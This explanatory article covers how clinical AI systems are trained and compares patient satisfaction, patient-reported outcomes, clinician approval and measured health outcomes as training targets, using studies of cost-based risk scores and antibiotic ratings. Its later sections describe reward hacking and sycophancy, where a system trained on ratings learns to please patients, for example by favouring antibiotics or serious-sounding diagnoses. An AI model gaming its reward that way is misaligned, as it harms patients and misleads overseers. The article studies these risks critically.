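# Choosing the training target for clinical AI: patient reports, clinician approval or measured health outcomes

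## What clinical AI is trained on

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to help with medical decisions. Much of it classifies or predicts, for example by marking a suspicious shadow on a scan or estimating the risk that a patient will need intensive care. Other systems recommend what to do, such as which drug to give and at what dose, or whether a person who describes chest pain to a chatbot should call an ambulance. Some of these systems learn one narrow task from hospital records. Others are large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing and can discuss almost any medical complaint.

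Developers train clinical AI on something they can count instead of health itself, because no single number captures health and is available on time for every patient. An algorithm then adjusts the system until the count improves. The quantity that a system learns to predict or raise is its *training target*. A measurable signal that stands in for what people really want is a *proxy*. A hospital that wants its patients to live longer and feel better could train a system on star ratings, pain scores, how often doctors accept the advice, or deaths within ninety days, and each choice would probably produce a rather different system.

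### Predicting a label and choosing a treatment

In *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, a study of dosing for the blood thinners heparin and warfarin, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) compare predictive modelling with decision-making. In predictive modelling, a function *f* takes a patient's features *x* and returns a prediction *ŷ*, which should be as close as possible to a known label *y*, such as a physician's diagnosis. In decision-making, a rule *h* takes the same features and returns an action *a*, which is scored by a *reward*, *r(x, a)*, because there is no label for the correct action. A reward is a number that the system receives for an action or reply and learns to increase. A rule like *h*, which maps a patient's situation to a recommendation, is called a *policy*, and doctors have policies in this sense too.

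Every patient in a training set for diagnosis has a diagnosis, so a developer can mark any prediction right or wrong. For treatment, the records contain only the result of the option the clinician chose. If a patient received a high dose of heparin and bled, nobody knows what would have happened with a low dose.

Comparing that patient with others who received the low dose is of limited help, because their doctors had reasons for giving it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes this as the core difficulty in intensive care, where the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record only partly captures. Patients on drugs that raise blood pressure die more often than patients not on them, largely because doctors reserve those drugs for people whose circulation is failing. This distortion is called *confounding by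 indication*.

Whether a system predicts or recommends depends partly on how people use it. A system that predicts survival under each of three treatments becomes a recommender when someone picks the treatment with the best forecast. A system that predicts what a doctor would have prescribed also becomes a recommender if a nurse follows the prediction.

### How a signal becomes behaviour

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers, called labels. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a patient's data into a guess. A loss function measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, repeating the process across the whole set of examples. Language models first learn this way from ordinary text, because the next word in a sentence can serve as the label. Developers then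 continue training them on medical questions and answers. A treatment system can learn the same way if the label is whatever the doctor prescribed. Engineers call this *behaviour cloning*, and the system learns doctors' habits as well as their skill.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system on rewards instead of correct answers. The system tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes one such system, which recommends a first treatment for a common stomach bacterium and aims to raise the share of patients whose infection clears.

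For a language model the mechanics look slightly different. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, took 6,900 questions about 702 hospital admissions, such as whether a patient would need dialysis before discharge. For each one the model wrote out its reasoning and a probability four times over. The later notes settled what had happened, and each attempt earned

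r = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 earns −0.11 when the event happens and −2.30 when it does not, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The algorithm then makes the attempts that beat the average of their group more probable and the others less so. The resulting model only forecasts. Reinforcement learning does not by itself produce a recommender; for that, the reward has to depend on the treatment that the system picks.

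Trial and error on real patients could kill them, so most reinforcement learning in healthcare is *offline*, as Zhao notes, meaning that the algorithm learns only from records of past treatment. The other option is to use a simulator. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one from 20,092 intensive-care stays. It takes a patient's state and a proposed dose and predicts the next state and the likely outcome. A language model practises on these simulated patients, so it also learns the simulator's errors as if they were true.

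Chatbots usually go through a further training stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's ratings or from a model that predicts those ratings. The standard form has three steps.

1. The language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, and the scores must fit the rule that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that about 88 people in 100 would choose A.
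3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

After the second step, no one needs to look at the individual answers. The language model is trained to score well on an estimate of the raters' judgement, and that estimate reflects anything that swayed them, including an answer's tone, length and apparent confidence. The same software can use ratings from patients or doctors, but the model can learn different things from each.

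### Four families of signal

*Patient satisfaction* is a patient's rating of the care or the conversation, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply.

A *patient-reported outcome* is a patient's own report of symptoms, function or quality of life, usually on a validated questionnaire (one that researchers have checked to see that it measures what it should). eCQI Resource Center's *Patient-reported outcome (PRO)*, a US government reference page on quality measurement, also includes health behaviours such as smoking and diet. It requires the report to come straight from the patient, with no interpretation by a clinician or anyone else.

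*Clinician approval* is a clinician's acceptance, preference, grade or past decision, used to judge whether a recommendation is good. Past decisions are easy to overlook as a form of approval, but a system that imitates old prescriptions treats each one as approved by the clinician who wrote it.

A *measured health outcome* is a recorded event or measurement of health after treatment, such as death, stroke or readmission to hospital. These events can take years to occur, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint* instead, which is an earlier measurement, such as a cholesterol level, that stands in for the event.

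Satisfaction ratings record what patients think of a service, while symptom questionnaires record their symptoms. People confuse the two because both come from the patient. A man with back pain might give a chatbot five stars after it listens and agrees that he needs a scan, then report a month later that his pain is still seven out of ten. Both answers could be honest, even though only the second measures his pain. Conversely, a patient whose doctor refuses a sleeping pill may leave one star but sleep better a few months later. Some questions, such as "How satisfied are you with your pain relief?", measure both opinion and symptoms, and developers who train on them should know that.

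Clinicians also report on two things, the patient's health and the recommendation. The *patient focused drug development glossary* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts assessments of health by whether they come from the patient, a clinician, another observer such as a parent, or a performance test. A clinician-reported outcome describes the patient's condition, as when a dermatologist grades a rash, and counts here as a measured health outcome. Clinician approval is a judgment of the recommendation, and a doctor can approve a recommendation before treatment begins. The FDA notes that clinicians cannot directly assess symptoms that only the patient knows, such as the intensity of pain.

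Patient satisfaction and clinician approval both record a judgement of the recommendation, and both are called *approval signals*.

| Signal | What it measures | Who observes it | How soon it arrives | What it costs | Can the system influence the person reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient satisfaction | Opinion of the care or conversation | The patient | Seconds to days | Very little; an app can ask after every chat | Yes, directly, through tone, reassurance and agreement |
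| Patient-reported outcome | Symptoms, function, quality of life | The patient | Days to months | Moderate: questionnaires, reminders, chasing people who do not reply | Partly, by shaping expectations and the way patients describe symptoms |
| Clinician approval | Professional judgement of the recommendation | A clinician, or a model that stands in for one | Seconds to weeks; past decisions are there already | High for fresh expert grades, low for decisions on file | Yes, through persuasive explanations and growing reliance on the system |
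| Measured health outcome | Events and measurements after treatment | Laboratories, devices, registries, hospital staff | Hours for a blood test, years for survival | Low if the hospital records it anyway, high if it needs follow-up | Hardly for death; more for events that depend on someone's decision, such as discharge |

The cost column ranks the signals by effort and omits prices, because those depend heavily on what a hospital already collects. Every signal should move when patients get better, so the last column covers only how far a system can move it without changing patients' health.

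Measured outcomes are the hardest to influence through persuasion, but using them still requires care. Zhao points out that deaths matter but are too sparse to give a learning algorithm much information, and that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. Speed also draws developers toward user ratings, since a busy chatbot can collect more thumbs-up ratings in an afternoon than a hospital records deaths in a year.

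### Two systems

The first example is a system for dosing drugs in intensive care. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) chooses one of 25 combinations every four hours, each pairing one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

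The system learns from two signals. A language model is trained to imitate the doses that clinicians gave in past cases, which makes clinician approval its target. A separate critic learns from the outcome recorded at the end of each patient's stay and estimates how well a patient will do after a given dose. When the system runs, the language model proposes several doses and the critic selects one.

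Pei and colleagues did not train the language model on outcomes directly, for two reasons. A five-day stay involves thirty of these decisions, so training on the single result at the end would require dividing credit among all thirty, and among the fragments of text that expressed each one. The records also contain no results for doses that patients did not receive. For patients whose data was not used in training, the estimated value of the system's policy exceeded that of the clinicians' by 0.214 units of reward (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This figure is an estimate, calculated from old records, of what might have happened, and no patient received a dose from the system.

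In the second example, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's language models to conduct the first interview with a psychiatric patient. During training, a simulated patient answers the model's questions, and a grading model then scores the transcript against a clinical rubric to produce the reward. This is an indirect form of clinician approval, because a machine applies the professional standards.

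The researchers had 32 psychiatrists play patients in conversations with the trained model and with its untrained version. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them, and they scored the trained model higher in 46 of 60 matched pairs. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained version, and improved most in history-taking. Its grade for fostering a relationship with the patient was only 0.20 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

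After each chat, the psychiatrists who played patients filled in a satisfaction questionnaire, which was used to evaluate the system but not to calculate its reward. On four items about empathy and welfare, they also rated the trained model higher, by 3.18 to 2.63 out of 5. This is some evidence that the rubric did not teach the model to be thorough but cold. However, a psychiatrist playing a patient may welcome a sixty-turn interview that would exhaust a person in real distress.

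### What today's medical models learn from

These two systems are research projects with unusually explicit rewards. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects the results of treatment, surveys the training data of models for general medical use from 2023 onwards. It covers 16 language models and 4 health-record models, which work on sequences of medical events instead of prose. The figures below come from counting the entries in that survey.

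| Kind of training data | Language models (of 16) | Health-record models (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 16 | 0 |
| Medical publications | 16 | 0 |
| Question-and-answer sets, many from medical exams | 15 | 0 |
| Clinical trials | 14 | 0 |
| Clinical guidelines | 14 | 0 |
| Real patient data (notes, images, diagnoses) | 9 | 4 |
| Treatments paired with outcomes | 0 | 4 |

More than half of the language models were trained on real patients' data, but none were trained on records that link a treatment to what happened to the patient, such as discharge, relief of symptoms or death (bottom row). One was trained on genetic and outcome data from the UK Biobank, a large research database, but without the treatments. Four other models were trained on records that link treatments to outcomes. They are small, with between 121 million and 1 billion parameters, compared with 3.8 billion to 540 billion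 for the language models whose size is public.

Some of the entries are inferences. If a large model was trained on an extensive web crawl, Kaul and Khurshid assumed that the crawl included guidelines and trial reports. They caution that it is not always possible to clearly separate what a model was trained on from what it looks up during use. They also left out models for highly specific tasks, which excludes both sepsis systems described above. Those systems show that language models and outcome data can be combined, at least for sepsis.

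A subtler limit of the survey is that it counts the data used in training, not the targets. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of health-record models called Comet, trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients. Comet learns to predict the next event in a record, such as a diagnosis, prescription or laboratory result. Correctly predicting a stroke counts for as much as correctly predicting a recovery, so although the records cover a vast number of treatments and what followed them, the training does not favour good outcomes over bad ones.

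Likewise, a guideline in the training data is just one more document to predict unless a developer builds it into the reward. For example, *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a language model for liver cancer whose reward combines accuracy, clinical interpretability, clinical evidence and consistency with guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid favor relying less on guidelines and clinicians' opinions and more on outcomes. Their survey establishes the narrower point that the general-purpose language models now answering medical questions learned about treatment mainly from what people have written about it.

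### The order of the task

Anyone choosing or judging a training target should start with the goal. The FDA glossary describes clinical benefit as an improvement in how a patient feels, functions or survives, and a development team must decide which of these it means, for which patients and over what period. Zhao wants this written down before anyone compares algorithms, including who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

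Once the goal is fixed, the team can use existing data to check how well each candidate signal tracks it, for example whether health improves when satisfaction rises. A good match is necessary but not enough, because those data don't show what happens when an AI system is optimised for the signal. The team also needs to predict the effects of that optimisation. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. In AI, one form of this is *reward hacking*, where a system gains reward in ways that lower the true objective. With approval signals, it often appears as *sycophancy*, where the system agrees with or pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

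It makes sense only then to choose one signal, or to combine several and set limits that apply no matter how much reward breaking them would earn. The last step is to test the finished system against the original goal, using a measurement that was not used in training.

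## Checking whether a signal tracks health, with patient satisfaction as the test case

Hospitals, insurers and national surveys have records with both a candidate signal and the patient's later health. To check whether the signal tracks health, a development team needs to set a goal, choose a suitable dataset and make four comparisons.

The goal has to be something that happens to patients, such as survival at one year or fewer days of breathlessness. "Better care" is too vague to look up in a record. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this goal the ideal target and the training target the actual target. They work out the ideal target from the decision that the algorithm informs. In emergency triage, an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm but a missed critical condition may be fatal, so the goal is to miss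 as few critical conditions as possible. Unnecessary selections matter more in a programme with a fixed number of places, because a place given to a healthy person is no longer available to a sick one.

The dataset must record the signal and the goal for the same people, with the goal measured after the signal. It must also show how ill each person was at the start. Missing questionnaires matter too, because people who have died or given up on the clinic do not return them.

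The team then compares the signal with the goal in four ways.

1. *Across all patients.* People with a higher signal should have better health afterwards. If they don't, the team can stop here.
2. *Within levels of illness.* Suppose that well people rate their care 9 out of 10 and nearly all survive the year, while seriously ill people rate it 6 and one in ten die. Ratings would predict survival across the whole dataset even if, among the ill, satisfied patients died just as often as dissatisfied ones.
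3. *Within patient groups.* The same value of the signal should mean the same state of health whatever a patient's race, sex, income or language.
4. *Among the highest-scoring cases.* A relationship can hold across the middle of the range and fail at the top, which is where training pushes a system.

For the comparison between groups, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend a simple graph. The analyst sorts patients into bins by the algorithm's score along the horizontal axis and plots the average of the ideal target for each bin on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each group. The same graph works for a raw signal. If *H* is health, *S* the signal and *A* the group, a signal that means the same thing for groups *a* and *b* satisfies

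E[H | S = s, A = a] = E[H | S = s, A = b]

at every value *s*, where E stands for the average. On the graph, the two lines coincide. The analyst should redraw the graph with several measures of health. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* adds a practical point: the test requires only scores and outcomes, so a hospital can run it on a product whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret.

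### A score that predicted cost

The best-documented failure of this check involves money. Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The main sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile as candidates for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

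The tool used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have approved the tool.

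Obermeyer and colleagues found a different result when they plotted health against the score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport or time off work. The researchers also suggest distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients as possible reasons.

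To measure the consequences, they simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. The table shows how much of each outcome those patients accounted for.

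| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

No outcome column varies by more than 4.4 percentage points, so a team comparing the models on predictive performance would probably have found all three acceptable, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubles across them.

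Doctors' review corrected a little of the bias caused by the label, but far less than a different label would have. Among patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection at the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model's design unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

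The health measure also has faults. A chronic condition is recorded only if someone diagnoses it, which would tend to hide illness among people with poor access to care, so the true gap may be wider. A count of conditions also measures need, whereas the hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need are the ones who would benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues state this assumption but do not test it.

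### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues from this case that algorithms trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it widely, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than other sources of bias.

A little algebra shows why. Let a patient's costs *C* equal the care they need, *N*, minus the care they need but never get, *G*:

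C = N − G.

Suppose a model predicts *C* perfectly. Every patient with a score of 10 has *N* = 10 + *G*. If the missing care, *G*, averages 0 in one group and 2 in another, patients with this score have average needs of 10 in the first group and 12 in the second. More data and a better algorithm would improve the prediction of *C* but would not change the gap of 2. Mullainathan (2021) said in a lecture that if Black patients use less care at every level of health, an accurate prediction of use is a biased prediction of health.

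Additional information can make a model worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that developers should leave out a feature if it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Distance from a hospital could be such a feature if people who live far away spend less on care and are sicker as a result.

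Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues found similar mismatches elsewhere in their work with health organisations. A common emergency department triage scale is meant to find patients who need immediate attention, but it relies partly on a forecast of how many resources each patient will use. Models described as predicting the onset of a disease usually predict the appearance of a billing code for it.

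*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) formally works out a logical limit of this check. Nobody can observe health directly, so the analyst tests a score against a second proxy, such as blood pressure. Suppose this proxy is a consequence of health and has no other link to the patient's group. If patients with the same score then differ in blood pressure by group, they must also differ in health. But equal blood pressure does not establish equal health, because a noisy measure can miss a real difference. A failed check is therefore better evidence than a passed one, provided that the second proxy is sound.

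Patient satisfaction has a similar problem. A rating reflects any benefit the patient felt, but also the doctor's manner, the waiting time, whether the patient got what they came for, and how generously they rate things in general. A model could predict ratings perfectly and still have learned mostly about factors other than the benefit.

### The most satisfied patients in America

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known attempt to relate patient satisfaction to survival. The researchers analysed 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year, using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which follows a nationally representative sample of Americans over two years. Respondents reported how often doctors and other providers had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all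 their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the five answers on a common scale and divided people into four groups, from least to most satisfied.

The researchers used data on satisfaction from the first year and on hospital use and spending from the second. They also had death records to the end of 2006 for 36,428 people, who were followed for an average of 3.9 years. Of these, 1,396 died. The researchers adjusted for factors including age, income, education, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and the amount of care each person had used in the first year. The table compares the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied quarter.

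| Outcome | Most satisfied against least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency department visit | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Any hospital admission | Odds ratio 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% |
| Death | Hazard ratio 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |

A hazard ratio of 1.26 means that the most satisfied quarter of people died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied quarter. The hazard ratios for the two middle quarters, 1.08 and 1.02, were not statistically distinguishable from 1. The higher death rate appeared only at the top of the scale, which is the range the fourth comparison is meant to check.

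Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors please patients by granting requests for tests and drugs of little value, some of which do harm. Another possible explanation is that illness makes people more satisfied, since patients with a serious disease depend on their doctors, see them often and may be grateful. Fenton and colleagues offered two findings against this. More satisfied patients reported better physical and mental health, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 (1.10 to 1.88) after excluding those in poor self-rated health and those with three or more chronic diseases.

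This defence is weaker than it looks because the count of chronic diseases covered only eight conditions and left out cancer, kidney failure and dementia. A person with advancing cancer could be counted as having no chronic disease, and the adjustment would then reflect the illness only through self-rated health and the previous year's use of care. Some very ill people may also be unusually content. After adjustment, people in the survey who called their health poor had 33% higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter than people who called it excellent, while everyone in between had lower odds.

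The size of the effect also makes it hard to attribute the extra deaths to extra care. Being in the most satisfied group was associated with about one extra person admitted to hospital per hundred each year, or roughly four per hundred over the follow-up if the difference persisted. If the least satisfied died at the whole sample's rate of about 3.8%, a 26% increase means one extra death per hundred. Extra hospital care could account for that only if it killed about one in four of the additional patients admitted, or one in twenty at the lower end of the confidence interval for the increase in deaths. Extra prescriptions might explain some of the deaths, but a 9% rise in drug spending doesn't obviously explain so many.

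Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the same survey in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separating deaths that good medical care can prevent from deaths that it cannot. If overtreatment or poor treatment explained the link between satisfaction and mortality, the link should appear among the preventable deaths. They found a significant association only for deaths that medical care could not have prevented. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with mortality, and sick people plausibly get more time. More than half of the respondents had also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale a year later, so a single year's score is an unreliable measure of anyone's care.

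Residual confounding is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the excess deaths, but that does not make satisfaction a good proxy for health. If satisfaction tracked health, the most satisfied patients should have had lower mortality. They did not, although the same confounding could be hiding some benefit. Fenton and colleagues did not want health systems to disregard satisfaction, and argued that nobody fully understands what drives it as currently measured.

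Satisfaction in the survey also differed between patient groups. With health status and the other personal characteristics held equal, college graduates had 22% lower odds of being highly satisfied than people who never reached high school, and Black respondents had 17% higher odds than White respondents. Each additional year of age raised the odds by about 2%. These differences might reflect better or worse treatment, but they might equally reflect what people expect and how they use a rating scale. A developer who pooled raw ratings from all these groups could not tell which explanation was right.

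### Hospitals with satisfied patients

Studies that compare hospitals give more support to satisfaction as a signal of health. *Patient Satisfaction and Its Relationship With Clinical Quality and Inpatient Mortality in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Glickman, Boulding and colleagues, 2010) covered heart attack patients in 25 US hospitals. Hospitals with higher satisfaction scores had lower risk-adjusted mortality, even after the researchers adjusted for how closely each hospital followed treatment guidelines. *Relationship Between Patient Satisfaction With Inpatient Care and Hospital Readmission Within 30 Days* (Boulding, Glickman and colleagues, 2011) covered a much larger set of hospitals. For heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, higher overall satisfaction and higher satisfaction with discharge planning were each associated with fewer readmissions.

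Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reviewed 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*. Across many diseases and settings, they found consistent positive associations between patient experience and outcomes including measured health, self-rated health, adherence to treatment and use of preventive care. Some of these associations are weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because a cheerful person may rate both their doctor and their own health highly. That does not explain the results on death and readmission. However, Fenton and colleagues cite earlier work on vulnerable older patients in which satisfaction had no association with the technical quality of care.

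These findings can all be true because some of the studies compare hospitals, while Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients. A hospital's score averages out the temperaments and wishes of thousands of patients, so it mostly reflects how the hospital is run, such as whether nurses answer the bell, whether staff talk to each other, and whether anyone explains the tablets before the patient goes home. A well-run ward would do better on those questions and on survival. An individual patient's score depends much more on who they are and how ill they are.

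A clinical AI system trained on ratings learns from the difference in rating between one recommendation and another for similar patients. Hospital averages provide almost no information about these differences, because a hospital could rank first in the country for satisfaction while its patients rated individual visits higher when the doctor prescribed what they asked for.

### Antibiotics for a cold

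Respiratory infections offer close to the comparison a developer needs, because the right treatment is known for some of them. Viruses cause most of these infections, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses while exposing patients to side effects and encouraging resistant bacteria. Telemedicine companies also ask for a star rating as soon as the visit ends, much as chatbot companies do.

Healthcare Dive reported on a 2018 study by Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, in which 85 doctors held 8,437 online visits for respiratory infections and prescribed antibiotics in about 66% of them. Patients who received an antibiotic were the most likely to give top marks. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study suggests antibiotic stewardship, high provider ratings can coexist* reports that an antibiotic more than tripled the odds of a five-star rating. Parents' ratings followed a similar pattern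 in an analysis of 12,842 online visits for children, covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth pediatric visits more likely to rate 5 stars when parents get antibiotics, study finds*. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 55% of those visits and were more likely to get five stars when they did.

Some respiratory infections call for antibiotics, so some high ratings in those studies might have reflected good care. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) removed most of that doubt in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* by limiting their sample to adults with an upper respiratory infection or bronchitis, for which they consider antibiotics never indicated. They also excluded visits with another diagnosis that might justify the drug. The telemedicine company trained its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain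 the refusal. Patients rated 47,695 of the 68,607 visits.

| What the patient received | Top rating, visits in the 2018 study | Top rating, company with antibiotic training (2021–22) |
|---|---|---|
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |
| A drug other than an antibiotic | 86% | 95.6% |
| An antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |

The order is the same in both columns. In the later study, after adjustment for diagnosis, season, and patient and provider characteristics, the odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription (2.03 to 3.23), and 1.55 times as high with another drug. The contrast was largest for one-star ratings, which patients gave to 2.4% of visits without a prescription and 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic.

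Kambam and colleagues question whether gaps of a few points among such high ratings matter in practice. The gaps probably don't matter for judging an individual doctor, but they matter more for a training target, because an algorithm that treated them as causal would learn that antibiotics are the best response to a cold.

The same study contains the strongest evidence in favour of satisfaction. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in only 14.8% of visits, yet over 95% of their ratings were five stars. They prescribed almost 75% less often than published telemedicine rates for upper respiratory infections and 50% less often for bronchitis. Good care can satisfy patients if clinicians take the time to explain it. Each extra minute of conversation raised the odds of five stars by about 3%, whatever the patient received. But a diagnosis of bronchitis earned better ratings than a diagnosis of an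 upper respiratory infection, perhaps because patients felt that the more serious name validated their symptoms. A diagnostic chatbot trained on ratings could learn to favour the more serious-sounding diagnosis.

None of these studies assigned prescriptions at random, so patients who received antibiotics may have differed from the others in ways that affected their ratings. Evidence from face-to-face care also suggests that the effect depends on what the patient wants. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of outpatients with acute cough in several countries, 95% were satisfied with the consultation. Getting antibiotics made no detectable difference to satisfaction among patients who had not hoped for them, but patients who had hoped for them and did not get them had 61% lower odds of being satisfied.

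The clinicians in that study were poor judges of whether patients were satisfied. Their impressions matched the patients' own answers in 89% of cases, but because nearly everyone was satisfied, the agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A review of prescribing in primary care, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, found lower satisfaction in practices that prescribe few antibiotics and higher satisfaction among patients who received information and reassurance.

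### The dispute over pain questions

Pain relief raised the same issue across the US. The government's standard survey of hospital patients, HCAHPS, used to ask how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. The answers counted towards a score that affected hospitals' payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. As deaths from opioids rose, many doctors and some members of Congress argued that the questions gave hospitals a financial reason to prescribe addictive painkillers.

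The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the survey, replied that it knew of no scientific study linking scores on these questions to opioid prescribing. In 2016 it nevertheless decided to remove the questions from the payment formula, starting with the 2018 financial year. In 2018 it replaced them with questions about how staff talked to patients about pain, and in 2019 it dropped those too.

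Both sides had a case. A hospital-wide survey score is a blunt incentive, and it is hard to show that it changed what any doctor prescribed. The pressure is easier to see in a single visit. *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction* (Jerant, Fenton and colleagues, 2018) found that patients were less satisfied when a clinician turned down their request for pain medication, another new drug, a referral or a laboratory test.

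The two original questions also differed more than the argument implied. When patients report how often their pain was well controlled, they are coming close to reporting a symptom, and a hospital that wants to reduce suffering needs that information. When they report whether staff did everything they could, they are judging the staff, and a patient who was refused a second dose of morphine for good reasons may well answer no. Removing both questions ended the bad incentive, but the agency also lost the information about pain.

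### Which parts of satisfaction to trust

Patients' answers about specific parts of care are probably the most informative about health. Patients can observe whether someone explained the diagnosis, listened to them or planned the discharge, and the hospital studies link satisfaction with discharge planning to fewer readmissions. Good communication could also plausibly improve health, since patients who are satisfied with their doctors are more likely to follow their advice. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between hospitals, though, so a team would need to confirm it for its own service.

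Overall star ratings fail the check as a guide to treatment. Patients cannot usually tell whether a diagnosis was correct or a drug necessary, and in the clearest test available, colds and bronchitis, they gave the highest ratings to visits that ended with the wrong drug. Part of a rating depends on whether the patient got what they asked for, and part on the patient's age, education or temperament, so a developer cannot use those parts to judge the treatment.

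Low ratings are worth reading individually because an average doesn't show the reasons behind them. A one-star rating may come from a patient whose symptoms a chatbot ignored or from one it rightly told to rest and drink fluids, and the patient's written comment often shows which.

Satisfaction ratings are most defensible for comparing versions of a system that give the same medical advice. If two versions both advise a patient with a cold against antibiotics, and patients prefer the way one of them explains it, the team has learned something useful about how to explain that advice. If the versions give different advice, the ratings should not decide between them.

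## What optimisation does to an imperfect signal

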